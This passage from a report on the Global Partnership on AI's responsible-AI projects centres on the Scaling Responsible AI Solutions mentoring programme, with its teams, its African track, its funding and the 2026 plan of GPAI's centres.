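The working group also published a final report on pandemic modelling that month, although the project wasn't one of the six on the OECD's list. The researchers had combined several predictive models to forecast the spread of COVID-19 and its social and economic effects. In 2023 they had recommended closer contact between modellers and decision-makers, and their 2024 report presented case studies.

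The table below separates projects that continued elsewhere from those that completed their reports and whose later history is unknown. The last column may be incomplete. According to the OECD, the centres are supporting nine GPAI Associated Projects in 2026, but its page lists only seven, so a project missing from the page could be one of the other two. Experts may also have continued their work at their own universities without using GPAI's name.

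| Project | Last official GPAI report, November 2024 | What followed | Named in the centres' 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media governance | Summary of work in 2024 | Pilot completed; the fate of the proposed larger study is unknown | No |
| Algorithmic transparency | Recommendations for governments | Completed, then continued elsewhere with the British government | No |
| Gender equality and diversity | Recommendations and policy guide | Completed; later work unknown | No |
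| Environment strategy (RAISE) | AI for Net Zero | Completed; Weave is related work with separate funding | No |
| Digital ecosystems | Case studies and templates | Completed; later work unknown | No |
| Pandemic modelling | Case studies of combined models | Completed; later work unknown | No |
| Scaling Responsible AI Solutions | Building an international community of practice | Continued as a GPAI Associated Project | Yes |

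## Scaling Responsible AI Solutions, the project that continued

Scaling Responsible AI Solutions is a free mentoring programme for teams that have built an AI system and want more people to use it. The working group ran it in 2023 and 2024. CEIMIA then continued it and was recruiting a third group of teams in January 2026.

The programme exists because a system can meet responsible AI principles while it is small and stop meeting them as it grows. *Scaling Responsible AI Solutions* (Howson, 2024) gives the example of weather prediction, where a model trained on one region's records will be inaccurate in a region with a different climate. Growth also makes biases in the data more serious, because they affect more people. When a company offers an AI service in a country where it has no office, it can be unclear whose laws apply. A larger system also needs more people to label data and check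 outputs, typically for very low wages in poorer countries.

Mentors can't solve every problem that teams face. The project's 2023 report had already found that a few corporations own most of the computing and data storage that AI depends on, and that investment is hard to get outside the main technology centres. The market also tends to reward whoever launches first, so a team that tests its system slowly and carefully may lose out.

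### How the mentoring works

Teams apply through a public call, and a committee of mentors and project leaders chooses among them. Applicants must have reached at least the pilot stage. The committee considers how firmly each system is based on responsible AI principles and what the team hopes to achieve by expanding. It also tries to balance subjects, regions, gender and the public and private sectors.

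Between June and November 2024, each team had six formal sessions with its lead mentor and supporting mentors. They used the early sessions to identify the team's most pressing problem. The mentors then helped the team write an analysis of the problem and an action plan with detailed steps, a timetable and ways to measure progress. The final report collected these documents so that other developers could learn from them.

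The 2024 round had a global track and a new track for sub-Saharan Africa:

| Track | Applied | Selected | Countries of the selected teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 11 | 8 | Poland (5), India (2), Mexico (1) |
| African | 31 | 13 | Cameroon (3), Kenya (3), Nigeria (2), Zambia (2), Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Uganda (1 each) |

Five of the eight teams in the global track were Polish, and two of those came from Orange Innovation Poland. The global track wasn't very selective, whereas the African track turned away more than half of its applicants. Howson counts eleven countries among the selected teams, but the report's own lists include only ten.

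CEIMIA's *Scaling responsible artificial intelligence solutions* describes the mentors as experts from all four GPAI working groups. The 2024 credits list 12 global mentors, eight from the Responsible AI Working Group and four invited specialists. The group's co-chairs, Rossi and Banifatemi, led the project with a third expert, Venkataraman Sundareswaran.

### The Jalisco screening tool

The government of Jalisco, a state in western Mexico, entered a tool that screens eye images for diabetic retinopathy. The condition damages the retina and can cause blindness, but it has no symptoms at first. According to Howson, early detection and treatment can cut the risk of blindness by 95%. About 500,000 people with diabetes in Jalisco need screening every year, and the state has only about 50 retina specialists, so each would have to screen some 10,000 people a year on top of treating patients.

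The team knew from published research that similar systems had performed very well on selected test images but less well in real clinics, where their accuracy varied and doctors couldn't always interpret the results. The mentors suggested three priorities. The tool's results had to suit local needs, because the team had trained it mainly on data from around the world. Jalisco needed a long-term plan for storing and sharing patients' data securely. The tool also had to fit into clinicians' routines and give results they could interpret.

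Working through these priorities exposed more specific gaps. The team needed a way to explain the system's decisions to clinicians and collect their comments, and a procedure for people to report harm or dispute a result. The mentors encouraged the team to consult clinicians further and to assess how much energy a larger system would use.

This advice was sensible and addressed the kind of failure that had undone earlier systems. The team changed its plan during the mentoring, but Howson's summary of the case doesn't mention any change in the tool's accuracy or in how clinics used it, and six sessions could hardly have produced one. Sandro Radovanović of the University of Belgrade, who mentored the team, also gives no later results in *Serbia's Involvement in the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI)*.

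### What the mentors found elsewhere

Mentors sometimes found a problem that a team had overlooked. Migam, a Polish company, was developing an animated avatar to translate into sign language. It had good rules for protecting its users' privacy, but much of its training video came from charities that had no proper agreements with the people filmed. Migam and its mentors designed a process to convert the video into numerical data, train the model on that data and then dispose of the recordings. They also planned a filter to select only those online videos that had a suitable licence.

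The process would reduce the risk of a leak, but deleting a recording doesn't make up for the lack of consent when it was made. Facial expressions are also part of sign language, so the numerical data must keep much of the information about people's faces. Migam would need to test whether anyone could still identify people from that data.

An Indian team's main obstacle was equipment. The team's AI system examines eye scans for a risk factor for glaucoma, and the mentors had no complaint about its data or accuracy. But the scanners are expensive and hard to move, so a cheap AI system would do little for remote areas without a scanner. The team planned to let clinics share scans with distant experts by QR code, but the clinics would still need scanners.

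The mentors had less success with AgentAnalytics.AI, another Indian company, which used a group of AI agents to check the work of other agents for fairness, privacy and similar qualities. The mentors thought the company was wrong to assume that safeguards on its platform would make every use of it responsible. They couldn't examine all the uses, because the company hadn't defined them. Nor could they evaluate how the system explained its decisions, because the developers were seeking a patent on the method. Mentors can't require a company to discuss any part of its system, even the most important one.

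According to Howson, most of the 21 teams had thought carefully about their users' privacy but less about the people whose data trained their systems. Developers and their clients generally knew about privacy and accuracy but much less about effects on jobs or local cultures. Teams also relied too heavily on technical fixes for problems that called for consultation. Howson recommends budgeting time and money for responsible AI from the start, because adding it later is difficult. These lessons rest on the experience of mentors and teams, without a comparison group, but the individual cases make them fairly convincing.

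### The African track

Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in developing countries, paid for the African track, which CEIMIA coordinated with the African Centre for Technology Studies (ACTS). The global track's mentors were GPAI experts and invited specialists, but CEIMIA had most of the African track's mentors under contract, so the African track depended more directly on outside money.

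The organisers trained the African mentors before the teams started. Between April and June 2024, 40 people took a ten-hour course on the project's methods, AI governance in Africa, ways to assess responsible AI, and gender equality. The final report credits 15 mentors in the African track, two of whom also appear on the lists of team members.

Local data were a problem for several teams. Greenlive Agriculture, a group of engineering students in Cameroon, wanted to help farmers use less water on tomatoes. The students couldn't find suitable local data, and they couldn't substitute figures from Australia or Morocco because crops there have different needs. Their mentors helped them narrow the project and improve their data collection. A team in Burkina Faso developing a health chatbot called Delia drafted a research protocol and rules for protecting patients' data. It also took the first steps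 towards working with the health ministry, hoping to test Delia in public hospitals.

According to CEIMIA, about 20 of the 40 trained mentors now lead the African track with IDRC and ACTS, while CEIMIA provides technical support under a formal agreement. ACTS has started a mentorship programme under the same name, with IDRC and two organisations that specialise in gender equality. Mentors meet monthly to share experiences, and the most promising teams can get further help, such as market research or computing power.

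An organisation outside GPAI's centres now runs a version of the project, which is the best evidence that the project can outlive the working group. In its 2025 call, *AI4D Innovation Scaling Challenge*, ACTS also invited applications for a related scheme that supports AI systems already in use in Africa. IDRC and the British government fund the wider programme. The call doesn't mention Scaling Responsible AI Solutions, so the scheme may have developed separately.

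### The third cohort

CEIMIA invited applications for a third global cohort in 2025. The programme was still recruiting teams on 16 January 2026, when McGill University's *Online Info Session* offered applicants a 45-minute introduction. The announcement's examples of past work, including the sign-language avatar and the glaucoma system, all came from 2024, so it seems that no global round took place in 2025.

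There is little public information about the third cohort so far. In late November 2026, the news list on CEIMIA's website had no headline about the chosen teams or their results. The 2024 round ended with a report in November, so a round that began in 2026 could still be in progress, or its results could still be unpublished.

### Why this project could continue

CEIMIA had its own national funding and a strong reason to spend it on this project, a mentoring programme that its director, Sophie Fallaha, calls one of the cornerstones of the centre's work. Once the project became a GPAI Associated Project, it could continue outside the official work programme.

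Outside donors have added to CEIMIA's resources. CEIMIA estimates that the projects it has taken part in since it began are worth CA$12.1 million in total. Apart from Britain's support for Weave, the largest contributions it lists are $3.6 million from Britain for work on data justice and trust and $1.5 million from Singapore for privacy technology. IDRC contributed $435,000 to projects that support low- and middle-income countries, and the African track may account for only part of that. Google's charitable arm has also paid for CEIMIA's work on making different AI rules and technical standards compatible, according to *CEIMIA in Action* (Le Peuch, 2026).

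Funding is only part of the reason mentoring continued when the social media project lost its place in GPAI. Mentoring is probably easier to sustain. Each round is complete in itself, so a year's gap doesn't undo earlier work, and a donor can pay for a single region. Governments also have little reason to object to advice a company has asked for.

### The Centres' new system and the 2026 plan

The three centres now organise their joint work as a cycle that starts with the annual innovation workshop. A "lab" does exploratory research, an "incubator" develops and tests promising ideas with governments and sponsors, and an "academy" turns the results into training. Scaling Responsible AI Solutions predates this cycle and most resembles the incubator, although it mainly helps other people's products to grow.

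The workshop in Tokyo on 28 and 29 May 2025 is an example of the first step. Participants split into 12 groups and designed projects on four themes: AI in poorer countries, the compatibility of international AI rules, multilingual and multicultural AI, and open-source AI. CEIMIA counts 140 participants from 36 countries, fewer than the OECD counts. Two new projects for 2026 build on the workshop, and one closely matches the multilingual theme.

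These are the seven projects that OECD describes from the nine in the 2026 plan:

| Project | Purpose | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling Responsible AI Solutions | Mentors teams as they expand AI systems | Responsible AI Working Group |
| Government Data Sharing Roadmap | Helps public bodies share data for AI | Probably Data Governance, judging by its subject and CEIMIA's role |
| VIADUCT | Helps data holders and AI developers agree on sharing training data | Not stated |
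| AI@Work Labs Network | Connects research labs that study AI and employment | Probably Future of Work, judging by its subject |
| Student communities | Trains students and connects them across countries | Future of Work Working Group, 2021 |
| Multilingual and multicultural AI | Develops data and models for more languages and cultures | New in 2026 |
| Living labs for impact | Will collect and share good practice online | New in 2026 |

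Some of the older projects are still expanding. The student project opened an Indian community on 16 February 2026, according to CEMCA's *Mini Innovation Workshop Report* (2026). The data-sharing project tried out its roadmap with public bodies in Nigeria, Turkey and Uruguay.

CEIMIA says its associated projects extend the founding work of the Responsible AI and Data Governance groups. The 2026 plan only partly supports this for the Responsible AI group, because only one of the seven projects, the mentoring programme, clearly came from that group.

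The centres' independence from the Plenary also has a drawback. After the 2026 workshop in Brazil, CEIMIA pointed out that the topics reflected Canadian priorities and said it intended to align its future work with Canada's national AI strategy. This leaves its associated projects more exposed to changes in the Canadian government's priorities.

### Influence on governments and developers

The OECD says the associated projects inform GPAI's policy discussions and help members reach consensus. The centres had a chance to contribute in this way at the Plenary in November 2025, where they showed their results to national delegates and worked on the plan for 2027. Le Peuch doesn't specify which results they showed, but lists agentic AI, computing capacity and measurement as discussion themes. No published Plenary decision has been found that draws on the mentoring project.

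There is somewhat better evidence that mentoring changes what developers do, but most of it comes from the teams and the organisers. The teams left with concrete plans, and several reported that the experience had changed their approach. Because the committee favoured teams committed to responsible AI, some would probably have made similar improvements anyway. Potential customers of AgentAnalytics.AI, for example, were raising the same concern about leaks of private information at the same time as its mentors.

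The project planned for a group of GPAI experts to follow up after the 2024 report, asking each team for evidence that it had met the targets in its plan and identifying any it had missed. The experts do not appear to have published their findings. For Jalisco, such a check could establish whether clinicians now use the tool and whether patients can challenge its results.
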